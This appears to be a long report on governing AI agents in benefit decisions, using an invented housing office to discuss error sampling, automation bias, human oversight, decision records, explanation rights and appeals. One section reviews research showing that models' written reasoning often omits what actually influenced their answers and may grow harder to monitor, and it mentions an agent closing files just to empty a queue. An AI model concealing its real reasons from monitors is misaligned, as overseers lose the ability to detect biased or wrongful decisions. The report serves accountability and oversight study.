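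That leaves the grants, which the office can sample. A random sample of 2 per cent of all decisions is 80 cases a day, slightly more than one reviewer's work. If 2 per cent of decisions are wrong, the office makes 80 errors a day. The sample will contain one or two of them on average, and none on about one day in five. Sampling therefore corrects very few errors, but it does measure the error rate. After 20 working days the office will have checked 1,600 cases, enough to estimate a true rate of 2 per cent to within about 0.7 percentage points.

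A sample aimed at refusals and unusual cases finds more errors. Suppose the 80 errors are spread as in the next table, where "unusual" grants are those with an income close to the limit, several employers or an attached letter.

| Decisions | Number a day | Errors a day | Random sample: cases | Random sample: errors found | Aimed sample: cases | Aimed sample: errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
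| Adverse | 800 | 40 | 16 | 0.8 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Unusual grants | 200 | 20 | 4 | 0.4 | 30 | 3.0 |
| Ordinary grants | 3,000 | 20 | 60 | 0.4 | 20 | 0.1 |
| Total | 4,000 | 80 | 80 | 1.6 | 80 | 4.6 |

The aimed sample finds almost three times as many errors for the same work, but its raw error rate of 4.6 in 80 cases, or almost 6 per cent, is well above the true rate of 2 per cent. To correct for this, the office has to calculate the rate for each group separately and weight it by the group's size. It should also keep some ordinary grants in the sample, because nobody can list every kind of unusual case in advance.

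Even the targeted sample misses 75 of the 80 errors. But each error it catches can help the office find others, because software tends to repeat its mistakes. If a reviewer finds that the agent counted a holiday bonus as regular income, the office can search for every file with such a bonus and correct them all.

An official has already approved the 40 wrong adverse decisions in the table, and real figures can be much worse. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, cite an estimate that 44 per cent of denials of US food assistance are incorrect. In US unemployment insurance, federal and state teams audit a random sample of eligibility decisions every quarter, whether or not software was involved. An office that already does this can use the results from before the agent's launch as a baseline.

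### Whether people correct bad advice

These calculations assume that a reviewer who looks at a wrong decision will recognise that it is wrong. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested this with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food-assistance rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, varying the chatbot's accuracy from 53 to 100 per cent between caseworkers.

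The next table shows the percentage of right answers on the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

| Difficulty | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75 | 85 | 30 |
| Medium | 54 | 79 | 22 |
| Hard | 22 | 68 | 13 |

Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer by themselves. The caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy also had almost no correlation (0.04) with its actual accuracy. They reported following about 70 per cent of its suggestions, and this share did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. They took a median of 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without, so they evidently did not spend extra time checking the suggestions.

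Caseworkers got 49 per cent of answers right on their own and 76 per cent with the best chatbots, which were 96 to 100 per cent accurate. Copying every suggestion would have raised their score by at least another 20 points. Because they rejected right answers as well as accepting wrong ones, a final human check on a very accurate agent could add more errors than it removes.

The housing office's officials might do better. The Los Angeles caseworkers cover many programmes and do not decide claims, and the researchers gave them deliberately difficult questions and asked them not to look anything up. Magesh and colleagues worked with officials at Colorado's labour department who do decide claims. Their tool used language models to suggest topics for follow-up and draft questions to claimants and employers, which the officials could edit. In a randomised trial on real past cases, the officials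 rated the tool highly, and its results were better than the historical record. But officials with the tool worked no better and no faster than a control group without it. The tool may have made different officials' work more alike.

The control group must therefore also have done better than the historical record. Perhaps the officials worked more carefully, or were interrupted less, because they were in a trial. An agency that had relied on user satisfaction and a before-and-after comparison would have credited the software with an improvement that happened without it.

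Training or selection may reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how US military cadets at West Point and members of the public used an AI system for military decisions. When the system gave wrong advice on easy tasks, the predicted chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The two groups differ in many ways besides training, and neither closely resembles benefit officials. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, all of which an agency can influence.

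People may also follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, which researchers call selective adherence. In a Dutch experiment, 904 participants judged teachers with the help of a prediction of each teacher's performance. They were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This did not differ significantly between predictions from an algorithm and those from a human expert, and participants showed no sign of a general bias towards the algorithm. The researchers found no selective adherence when they repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, but they did so shortly after the Dutch benefits scandal, which may have made officials unusually alert to discrimination.

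The housing office's agent can therefore pass the paired-file test while the service as a whole discriminates. If the agent wrongly proposes to refuse two applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and officials correct the one with the majority name more often, the unfairness comes from the review. The office should have officials review some of the paired files too, and compare how often they overturn the agent's proposals for different groups.

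### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 require human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Few cite any evidence that people can do what the rules require.

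Green's first objection is that people mostly can't provide the oversight expected of them. An agency can easily satisfy a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by having an official sign everything. Officials who do use their discretion often use it badly. In several US jurisdictions, judges have frequently overridden an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, and have often treated black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. "Meaningful" oversight usually requires officials to understand the system, but in some experiments, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

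The other objection is political. A rule requiring oversight that does not work makes a flawed system look safe and helps the agency adopt it. Austria's employment service, for example, has praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics pointed out its limitations, the service called it merely a "second opinion" for staff to review. Green adds that such rules shift blame from the leaders who chose the system to the officials who operate it.

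The reasoning can become circular, as it did in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing, provided that it did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useless unless it changes some sentences, and the court's concerns about its accuracy and fairness remain when it does.

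Green would therefore make an agency justify the system itself. Before using an algorithm in important decisions, the agency would publish a report showing that the task is suitable for an algorithm, that the algorithm is trustworthy and that the proposed oversight works. It would test the oversight in experiments, first with ordinary people and then with the staff who would oversee the algorithm. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report, as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, does for surveillance technology. A trustworthy algorithm could make most decisions that need little discretion, such as calculating the housing allowance. People would still make decisions that need a lot of discretion, such as those under the "good reason" clause, and would use an algorithm's help only if research showed that it improved their decisions.

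One reply to Green is that much of the evidence comes from people with little reason to care about the result. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. In the three studies where experts did something like their real job, the bias was much weaker, and the four studies without bias also used experts on suitable tasks. This weakens Green's claim that people are generally incapable of oversight. However, the caseworkers in Los Angeles are a counterexample to this reply, because the questions were about a programme they help people apply for.

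Field evidence also offers some support for combining people and algorithms. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a randomised trial in US child protection. Social workers read out an algorithm's risk scores in team discussions of some households, and followed nearly the same steps without scores for others. In the study's simulations of alternative arrangements, people working with the algorithm did better than full automation. A team that discusses each family has more time and information than a lone official with a queue of 70 files, so the result supports careful oversight more than quick approvals.

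Green's critique also applies to only part of what an agency can do. Green defines human oversight as judgement made when an algorithm produces a particular result. Officials can stop a faulty agent or audit a sample of its decisions without having to spot the error in one file under time pressure, and Green also recommends monitoring after adoption. The argument is therefore strongest against approval, the most expensive form of oversight, which the housing office needs for refusals.

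The office can improve approval by requiring officials to reach a preliminary decision before they see the agent's suggestion. Green cites evidence that people make better use of an algorithm when they work in this order. The housing agent could collect the documents, calculate the income and list any discrepancies, but show its proposed decision only after the official had recorded one. This saves less time than one-click approval, but the official has to read the file.

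Changing the order of work would not answer Green's point that oversight can legitimise an unjust system. If officials had checked the arithmetic in each Robodebt notice, they would have found it correct and sent the notice. Someone has to examine the rule separately from the cases. The public report Green proposes would have given outsiders a chance to notice that averaging produces false debts. Approval by elected politicians would not guarantee that such a flaw was caught, since a minister put Robodebt forward.

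### Oversight in six German agencies

Institutional oversight depends on how agencies organise it. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials, each from a different agency (three federal, two state and one municipal).

The officials said that separate units or individuals handle data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, with considerable authority and even the power to veto projects. Project teams consult them when something changes, such as when a project starts or adds a feature or a new kind of data. Oversight generally ends once they give approval. Several officials described the relationship as adversarial, and some said that their teams reduced a project's scope before the compliance units saw it. Only one official reported an AI-specific body with formal authority. Officials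 who had worked in mixed teams, in which compliance experts helped to manage the project, reported smoother work and more success.

Schmitz and colleagues argue that one-off approvals do not suit agents. An agent acts constantly and across departments, so a separate oversight unit would have to deal with far more events than it could discuss with the people doing the work. Schmitz and colleagues want the departments that use an agent to take over much of the continuous oversight, with central coordination, while specialist units still handle tasks such as testing before launch and occasional audits. They also recommend separate tools for technical staff and caseworkers, because most caseworkers cannot turn technical measurements into anything useful for their job.

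In the housing office, a one-off approval would miss many important changes. The supplier may replace the model, staff may edit the standing instructions, and parliament may raise the income limit, all without starting a "new project". Under the distributed arrangement, caseworkers would report wrong proposals, technical staff would watch the totals, and lawyers would check each change to the rules. One named official would receive all their findings and have the power to stop the agent. Without that official, each department might assume that another was dealing with a problem.

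Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that giving the job to the agent's users is risky, because the agent may influence their judgement. The officials they interviewed also said that their colleagues had heavy workloads and few digital skills, and saw extra oversight duties as a burden. Spreading responsibility without reducing anyone's caseload would probably add sign-offs without increasing scrutiny.

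Six interviews are a small basis for these conclusions. Even if the six agencies had been a random sample and had all described the same arrangement, as few as 60 per cent of German agencies might have had it. But the officials were volunteers from a course on AI that the first author coordinated, and most people on the course declined, often for security or privacy reasons. The interviews were planned to last about 30 minutes. The interviewer began by explaining what an agent was and later asked what would have to change, so the officials were largely predicting how oversight would work. The study shows that one-off approvals exist and why they might fail with agents, but not how common they are or whether distributed oversight works better.

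### Signs that oversight has become nominal

European data-protection authorities have long warned against human involvement that is only a "token gesture". The UK's regulator says a decision still counts as automated if a person merely "rubber-stamped" it. An agency can usually detect rubber-stamping from its own figures.

An override rate near zero is the best-known sign that officials are not really checking an agent's proposals, but it may only mean that the proposals are right. The office has to compare overrides with the errors that got through. Suppose officials overturn 8 of the 800 adverse decisions that the agent proposes each day, and a later audit shows that 5 per cent of the approved ones were wrong. The officials missed about 40 errors a day and caught at most 8, so they stopped at most one error in six. A target for overrides would not help, because officials could meet it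 by overturning correct proposals. Green points out that if an agent needs frequent correction, the agency should repair it or stop using it.

A more direct check is for the office to add proposals it knows are wrong to the queue and block any resulting letters from going out. If officials catch only 10 out of 40, their approval is giving applicants little protection. The office should tell staff about these tests and use the results to change the workload or the screen layout before it blames anyone.

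The time spent on each case is easier to measure. An official who closes 400 adverse files in a seven-hour day has spent an average of 63 seconds on each, too little time to read a two-page letter and compare it with the register. Averages can hide the problem, since one difficult file may take an hour while the next 50 take seconds. The office should therefore count how many files officials close faster than anyone could read them. Quick approval is harmless in some cases, such as when an applicant has withdrawn the claim, but officials should not approve most refusals this quickly.

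Workplace rules can also discourage officials from disagreeing with the agent. Some agencies have required a written justification and a supervisor's approval for each override. If accepting a proposal takes one click, a tired official has a good reason to accept. The housing office could ask for a short reason whether an official accepts or overrides a proposal, and should not count a careful override against anyone's daily target. Officials who only approve proposals may also lose the skill of deciding cases, so each should regularly decide some files from the start without the agent.

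Finally, someone on duty must be able to stop the agent without asking permission. If the agent makes 4,000 decisions a day and the supervisor has to wait two days for the minister's office to agree, it will make another 8,000 before it stops. The office running the agent can test this authority with a drill every few months, in which the supervisor stops the agent on an ordinary morning. During the drill, existing payments should continue, new applications should reach officials, and urgent cases such as threatened evictions should get an answer the same day. If the office no longer has enough trained caseworkers to do this, the supervisor will hesitate to stop the agent in a real emergency.

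## Giving reasons and keeping records

Suppose an official in the invented housing office has refused the cleaner's claim of exceptional hardship. Her May income was 30 euros over the limit, and her employer had confirmed her extra shifts until September, so the official concluded that the higher pay was more than a one-off. The office must now give her its reasons and keep enough evidence for someone else to check them later.

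### What reasons are for

Germany's Administrative Procedure Act requires authorities to state the essential facts and legal grounds behind a written decision. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required officials who end someone's welfare payments to state their reasons and the evidence they relied on.

Reasons help the cleaner decide whether to accept the refusal or contest it. If the letter gives her May income as 2,430 euros, she can notice that her employer has since corrected the figure, which she couldn't do if the letter stated only that she does not meet the conditions. Having to give reasons also makes the official look for a rule and a fact that support the refusal, and the official may discover that there are none. A court can then compare the stated reason with the evidence without deciding the whole claim again.

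Having to give written reasons disciplines decisions, because a caseworker finds it hard to write up a bad refusal. A language model weakens this discipline because it can produce a persuasive letter for either outcome in seconds. The caseworker should therefore record the reason for the decision before the model drafts any text.

Since the 1970s, German law has let an authority omit the reasons for a decision when it uses automatic equipment and the circumstances of the case do not call for them. This exception is sensible for granting a routine application, but an office should not rely on it when refusing one, routine or not.

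### Which rights to an explanation are in force

Some newer rights apply specifically to automated or AI-assisted decisions. The table compares them with the general duty, as of December 2026.

| Source | When it applies | What the person can get | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| General duty to give reasons | Most adverse decisions, however the office made them | The facts and legal grounds | In force, with national differences |
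| GDPR, Article 15 | Decisions based solely on automated processing, on request | How the system used the person's data | In force since 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant adverse decisions based on a high-risk system's output, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Applies on paper since August 2026 |
| Canada's directive | Federal decisions that an automated system makes or assists | Notice and an explanation, depending on the impact level | In force as government policy |

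Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the agency claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

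This kind of explanation works well for the income limit. The office can tell the cleaner that the calculator would have found her within the limit if she had earned 30 euros less. It can't explain hardship this way, because there is no number to change. She may also have no right to the explanation under Article 15, because an official decided her claim. To claim that right, she would have to argue, as in the SCHUFA case, that the official drew so strongly on the agent's proposal that the proposal was in effect the decision.

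Article 86 of the AI Act should fill this gap by giving people a right to an explanation from the agency that deploys an AI system. The right covers decisions based on the system's output even when a human is involved, as the guide *EU AI Act Article 86* points out.

It is doubtful that anyone can use Article 86 yet. The provisions of the Act that the Digital Omnibus had not postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026, if they did not apply already, according to the client alert *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The adopted text of the omnibus, published by the Council of the EU (2026), postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in another chapter, so it took effect. But the rule that makes a benefits system high-risk is in Section 1, which applies only from December 2027. The grace period for systems already in use could delay the right further.

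The cleaner could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the published list of high-risk uses. A court might accept this, but she would still have to overcome the grace period. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* records that the separate duty to tell people when a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them also has a grace period. For now, she should rely on the ordinary duty to give reasons.

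Canada's directive goes further in one respect, because it requires the government to explain some refusals without being asked. Under the 2023 text, a department that uses a system at the upper two impact levels to refuse a benefit must send an explanation with the decision, covering the system's role, the data, the criteria and the main factors behind the result. However, the directive is an internal government policy rather than a statute, so a refused applicant would usually have to base a court challenge on the general law of fair procedure.

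### The legal reason, the cause and the model's own account

When the cleaner asks why the agent proposed a refusal, she could get three different answers. The *legal reason* is the rule and the facts that justify the result, in this case that her income was above the limit and the extra pay was expected to continue. The *cause* is whatever inside the model produced the proposal, which might involve the wording of her letter or the name of her district. The model's *own account* is the text it writes about its proposal, such as "I considered the applicant's circumstances and found no exceptional hardship".

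The legal reason for a decision, the cause of the model's proposal, and the model's explanation can differ without anyone noticing. The legal reason for refusing an applicant may be sound even though the model proposed the refusal because of her district. The model's explanation may cite the income limit because refusal letters in its training data usually cite one.

Human decisions have the same problem. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) points out that a claims examiner who refuses a disability benefit may not know the real reason for the refusal, and that psychologists have found people's reports of their own reasoning unreliable. Administrative law has dealt with this by testing whether the stated reason and the evidence support the decision, without trying to establish what the official was actually thinking.

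A model's hidden bias can affect every file in the country, which justifies asking more of a model even if that might seem unfair. Under discrimination law, some causes of a decision also matter whatever reason the letter gives, and the office can use paired files to look for them.

### Whether written reasoning reveals the cause

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text seems to show directly why the model gave its answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that checking it for misbehaviour can be far more effective than checking only a model's actions and outputs. If an agent writes "close this file so that the queue is empty", a reviewer has good evidence of a problem.

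The absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that an expert favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. If an applicant's district swayed 1,000 of the housing agent's proposals and the agent mentioned this 25 per cent of the time, a reviewer reading its reasoning would find no mention of the district's influence in 750 of them.

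Those models are now old, but the prospects for their successors are worse in some respects. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues measured two abilities that make a model's written reasoning less informative, which are solving problems without writing any reasoning down and controlling what the reasoning contains. Base models that are better at predicting text, and some changes in architecture, improve the ability to reason without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase the control. Wang and colleagues call these measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

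*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects results in which better text prediction is strongly correlated with doing more work without written reasoning. According to OpenAI's documentation for Astra, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. AISI also found in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Comparing an income with a limit is easy for any of these models, so what an agent writes about a housing claim may have little to do with how it reached its answer.

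Even a model that needs to write out its reasoning may leave out what matters. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes *process*, the steps a model took, from *influence*, why it gave its answer. The agent might truthfully record that it read the letter, checked the register and consulted the guidance, but a reviewer still wouldn't know whether the applicant's spelling had affected its assessment of their hardship.

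Developers may be able to slow this trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. The training made reasoning more monitorable in all three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made less so. It also helped with models that had not been altered in this way. This is encouraging for monitoring, but text that helps someone predict a refusal can still omit the reason for it. If an agent always wrote "circumstances not exceptional" before it refused people from one district, the phrase would predict the refusals perfectly without mentioning the district.

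An office that wants to use an AI agent's written reasoning as a warning signal should ask its supplier how reliable that signal is. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes indicators for five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work. One is that the monitor catches harm when it reads the text. When several indicators look bad at once, the earliest broken condition shows where monitoring first failed.

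### What a decision letter may rest on

A decision letter should rest on the legal reason, and the office should be able to support that reason without the agent's own account. One test is to delete everything the agent wrote about its proposal and see whether the refusal is still justified. In the cleaner's case it is, because the register shows 2,430 euros, the coded rule sets a limit of 2,400, the employer confirmed the shifts, and a named official judged that this was not exceptional hardship.

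The letter should include all of those facts and explain why the funeral did not change the result. The agent may draft it if software copies the figures from the record and the official checks the rest. Caputo recommends that explanations cite specific evidence, which someone compares with the record. This catches invented payslips and irrelevant rules. It won't catch an explanation that cites a true fact which made no difference to the decision, so the office should also check claims about what mattered against how the system behaves in similar cases.

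If the office can't find a legal reason apart from the agent's text, it has no basis for refusing, and it must not ask the agent for a better reason afterwards. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), US courts have judged an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. This rule is more important when a model can produce a justification for any decision.

Even a well-supported letter doesn't show what caused the decision. If the agent and the officials accept funerals as hardship more often in wealthy districts, each refusal may still look reasonable on its own. Only comparing many files can reveal the pattern, which is one reason to keep records.

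### The record of one refusal

A decision record contains the inputs, rules, actions, versions and reasons someone needs to reconstruct a single decision. The next table shows the cleaner's decision record.

| Field | Entry for the cleaner's claim | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and sources | May income of 2,430 euros from the tax register, marked "confirmed", received 2 June; her letter of 5 June; the employer's reply of 8 July | Were the facts right, and who supplied them? |
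| Rule version | Income limit of 2,400 euros, in force until 30 June; hardship clause; guidance, version 7 | Did the office apply the law in force for May? |
| Model version | The supplier's exact build number and settings | Which other claims did the same software handle? |
| Instructions | Standing instructions, version 12, and the passages retrieved from the guidance | What had the office told the agent to do? |
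| Tool calls | Register queried; calculator returned "above the limit, hardship not yet considered"; letter inviting comment sent; file passed to an official | What did the agent do, and in what order? |
| Human steps | A named official read the letter, phoned the employer, recorded a refusal, then opened the agent's proposal; 31 minutes | Who decided, and did they examine the evidence? |
| Reason given | The full text of the letter, with a link from each fact to its source | What can she contest? |

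Each field also helps the office find related mistakes. If the employer later corrects May's income to 2,390 euros, the office can search the inputs for everyone else whose figures came from that employer. If the supplier admits that one build misread handwritten letters, the office can search by model version to find the affected claims. Without a record of the version, it would have to reopen all of a year's refusals or leave them all unchecked.

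The record must contain what the agent actually did, because the office can't rely on running the case again. A language model may give a different result for the same file, and the supplier may have withdrawn the old version. Staff should add corrections as new entries, because a record they can overwrite after a complaint is poor evidence.

The agent's written reasoning may be unavailable for the record. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that, according to suppliers' documentation in May 2026, OpenAI gave customers summaries of the reasoning but not the original text. Anthropic offered the full text or a summary, but omitted both by default for some models, including Fable. If the office receives such text, it should store it as model output, not in the field for reasons.

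Storage costs hardly limit record-keeping. Even at five megabytes per claim, including scans, the records for a million claims take up five terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk.

Privacy is a stronger objection. The cleaner's letter may describe relatives' illnesses and debts, and thieves and other departments would want a complete archive of such letters. The GDPR requires the office to keep no more personal data than it needs, for no longer than necessary. But the office has to keep enough to defend or correct its decisions. The AI Act's six-month minimum for a deployer's logs would be far too short for a dispute like Robodebt, which reached back about five years.

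The office can reduce the conflict by storing the one income figure it used rather than the whole tax file. It can delete drafts and duplicate scans early, and keep the fields in the table until the deadlines for challenging the decision or recovering money have passed. Auditors can usually work with codes instead of names. The office should also log everyone who opens a record, including its own managers.

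Checking for discrimination may require data that privacy law protects most strictly, such as ethnicity. The Digital Omnibus now lets deployers use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, if they meet safeguards, including strict access controls and deletion afterwards, and other data would not be enough. It does not require anyone to carry out these checks.

### Public registers

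A decision record covers one person's case and stays confidential, so outsiders need another way to learn which systems exist. The Dutch government opened a public algorithm register in December 2022, in which public bodies describe an algorithm's purpose, data, legal basis and human involvement. It covers simple algorithms as well as AI. In 2024 the United Kingdom made its standard form for similar descriptions, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, mandatory for central government departments.

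Outside checks found the Dutch and UK registers very incomplete. In October 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government, of which only 5 per cent (about 22) were in the register. The UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025, nearly a year after the standard became mandatory. Both registers have grown since, but their size doesn't show how many systems are missing. The Dutch auditors could calculate a percentage only because they asked the organisations directly.

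The US federal inventory is much longer. Caputo cites 3,611 uses of AI in the 2025 edition, of which agencies classed 445 as high-impact. An agency can count one product as several uses or several products as one use, so the longer list does not prove that the United States is more open.

Registers also describe systems as their owners see them. The invented office could truthfully write that an official decides every refusal, without saying whether officials had one minute or thirty to review each case. Publishing the error rate from the latest audit beside each entry would help, as would printing the entry's number in every decision letter. The cleaner's adviser could then look up the system that handled her claim. A national auditor could check for missing systems by comparing the register with purchasing records.

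### The Fourth Settlement argument

Caputo argues that AI could make government easier to scrutinise. Governments need expertise to deal with complex problems, but the more expert they become, the less courts, legislators and citizens understand what they are doing. Caputo calls this the capability-accountability trap. American law responded in three "settlements": expert commissions for the railways, the Administrative Procedure Act after the Depression, and judicial deference to agencies' expertise in the age of complex science. Each time, judges who could not assess the substance of a decision checked records and procedures instead.

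Those procedures have become a burden. In Caputo's example, changing one number in an air-quality standard took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble. The Supreme Court has recently moved power from agencies to courts, Congress and the president. Caputo reads this as an attempt to make government comprehensible again, but thinks it sacrifices expertise. AI might make complex decisions easier to understand without that sacrifice. A court or a citizen could use it to search a huge record and find the assumptions on which a conclusion depends.

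The government's own AI systems would also need to be open to scrutiny, so Caputo proposes a *Model and System Dossier*. It would describe what a system does, how much the official in charge actually decides, where the system's data came from, how it performed in evaluations and stress tests, and how the agency monitors it. It would also log changes, name those responsible, and record any limits set by the supplier and what the agency can reconstruct about individual decisions. The dossier would become part of the official record, so people could challenge a decision by pointing to gaps in the dossier.

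A second proposal would require the agency to give notice and explain the expected impact whenever a new version of a model materially changes results, the factors behind them or the groups affected. Suppose the housing agent proposes to accept 30 per cent of a set of test hardship claims before an update and 20 per cent of the same claims afterwards. Applicants would then face a stricter rule in practice, even though the statute hadn't changed.

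Courts would then practise "deference to audit". They would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had documented, tested and monitored its system and obtained independent verification. Caputo prefers this to making agencies explain each AI output in conventional legal terms, which encourages them to invent explanations after the event.

Critics could object that a proposal against excessive procedure itself adds procedure. Caputo replies that one audit can serve many decisions, but says the dossier is just another layer if the cost of audits rises in step with the complexity of the systems. In the invented office, an audit costing 100,000 euros adds ten cents to each of a million decisions. If the supplier updates the model 20 times a year and every update needs a new audit, the audits add two euros to each decision.

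Deferring to an audit also does too little for someone who receives a wrong decision. A system that is right 98 per cent of the time might pass a rigorous audit and still make 20,000 mistakes a year in the housing office. Caputo would let claimants win by identifying specific flaws, but someone refused an allowance rarely has the expertise to find them in a technical dossier. An audit can show that a method is reasonable on the whole, but the cleaner still needs a reason that fits her own case. The dossier should supplement that reason rather than replace it.

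Caputo concedes that an agency's internal auditors may share its blind spots, and that outside bodies need more technical staff. Suppliers may invoke trade secrets to avoid disclosure, so Caputo suggests confidential disclosure to courts and to experts working for people who challenge a decision. Officials may also use a technical system to hide a political choice, such as how many wrongful refusals to tolerate, unless they have to record who made that choice.

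Caputo's most ambitious hope is that researchers will one day inspect a model's internal workings and verify that it relied only on lawful considerations. The evidence on written reasoning does not rule this out, because such inspection examines the network's activity, not the text. But Caputo calls the present techniques limited and the prospect speculative. An agency could adopt the dossier and the notice of updates now, without waiting for better techniques.

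### Whether explanations make decisions acceptable

People say they want to know how governments use AI, according to a report covered in *Citizens want the benefits of AI* (Hale, 2026). Survey experiments test whether explanations change how people judge a decision.

Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) used two scenarios, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the algorithm's decision affected trust more than opening the algorithm to outside inspection did, and part of the effect extended to trust in the human decision-maker. But the effects were not consistent across the scenarios, so an office can't assume that an explanation format that works for visas will work for housing.

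Human involvement also seems to help. In an online experiment in Japan, Naomi Aoki (2021) found that people trusted AI more in planning nursing care when they learned that humans were still part of the decision. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) asked Germans about decisions on the EU's budget. Respondents considered decisions by an algorithm alone the least legitimate, but they rated the process and results about equally good whether politicians decided alone or together with an algorithm. The study of appeal rights described by the Max Planck Society suggests that benefit recipients may be harder to reassure.

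All of these are judgements about hypothetical cases, and approval can be a poor guide to quality. Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu (2020) found that people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and that this effect outweighed being told the algorithm was very biased against particular groups. A reassuring letter might therefore make a wrong refusal more acceptable, the opposite of what a duty to give reasons should achieve. The housing office could instead give volunteers refusal letters that are each based on a planted error, such as using last year's income limit, and count how many people find it.

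## Handling appeals, corrections and requests from citizens' own agents

When the cleaner reads in her refusal letter that she earned 2,430 euros in May, she asks her employer to check. The employer finds that it counted part of a shift twice and corrects the figure to 2,390 euros, which is below the limit. She now needs a way to get the refusal changed, and the housing office needs to find out whether the same error has affected other claims.

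### From one complaint to everyone affected

The table sets out a route from complaint to remedy. An office that stops after the third step helps only the people who complain.

| Step | What the office does | In the cleaner's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Gives the decision, the facts behind it, the deadline and a free way to object | She sees the figure of 2,430 euros and questions it |
| Pause | Holds back cuts and debt collection until the review ends | She receives provisional payments |
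| Review | Passes the file to an official who had no part in the refusal and can replace it | The reviewer confirms the new figure and grants the allowance |
| Correction of the cause | Changes the data, rule, instruction or software that led to the error | The tax register starts to report employers' later corrections |
| Search | Reopens other files with the same fault, without waiting for an appeal | The office finds other refusals based on figures that employers later corrected |

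The pause protects people from harm that winning later can't undo, such as an eviction. In Germany an objection generally suspends the decision, while in the Netherlands it generally does not. A new applicant has no payments to protect, so the office would have to start paying provisionally, which is a risk for the applicant too. If the cleaner receives 300 euros a month for three months and then loses, she owes 900 euros. The office could let her choose whether to take the payments, and waive the debt if the review took unreasonably long.

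The reviewer needs the decision record and the power to change the result, because if the reviewer can only recommend a change, the citizen has to wait again for someone else to decide. The agent can collect a new payslip, and could grant the appeal by itself if the registers now confirm that the citizen meets every condition, but it should never reject an appeal. The office should also promise that an objection can't leave anyone worse off. Otherwise, people who are unsure about one part of their allowance won't report an error in another.

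Finding the cause takes more work than changing the result. The employer made the first mistake here, but the agent also treated a figure marked "confirmed" as final, even though employers can still correct it. If the office blamed only the employer, the agent would miss the next correction in the same way. The search may also turn up families whom the office overpaid through no fault of their own, and people will learn to fear its corrections unless it normally waives those debts.

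### Why appeals miss most errors

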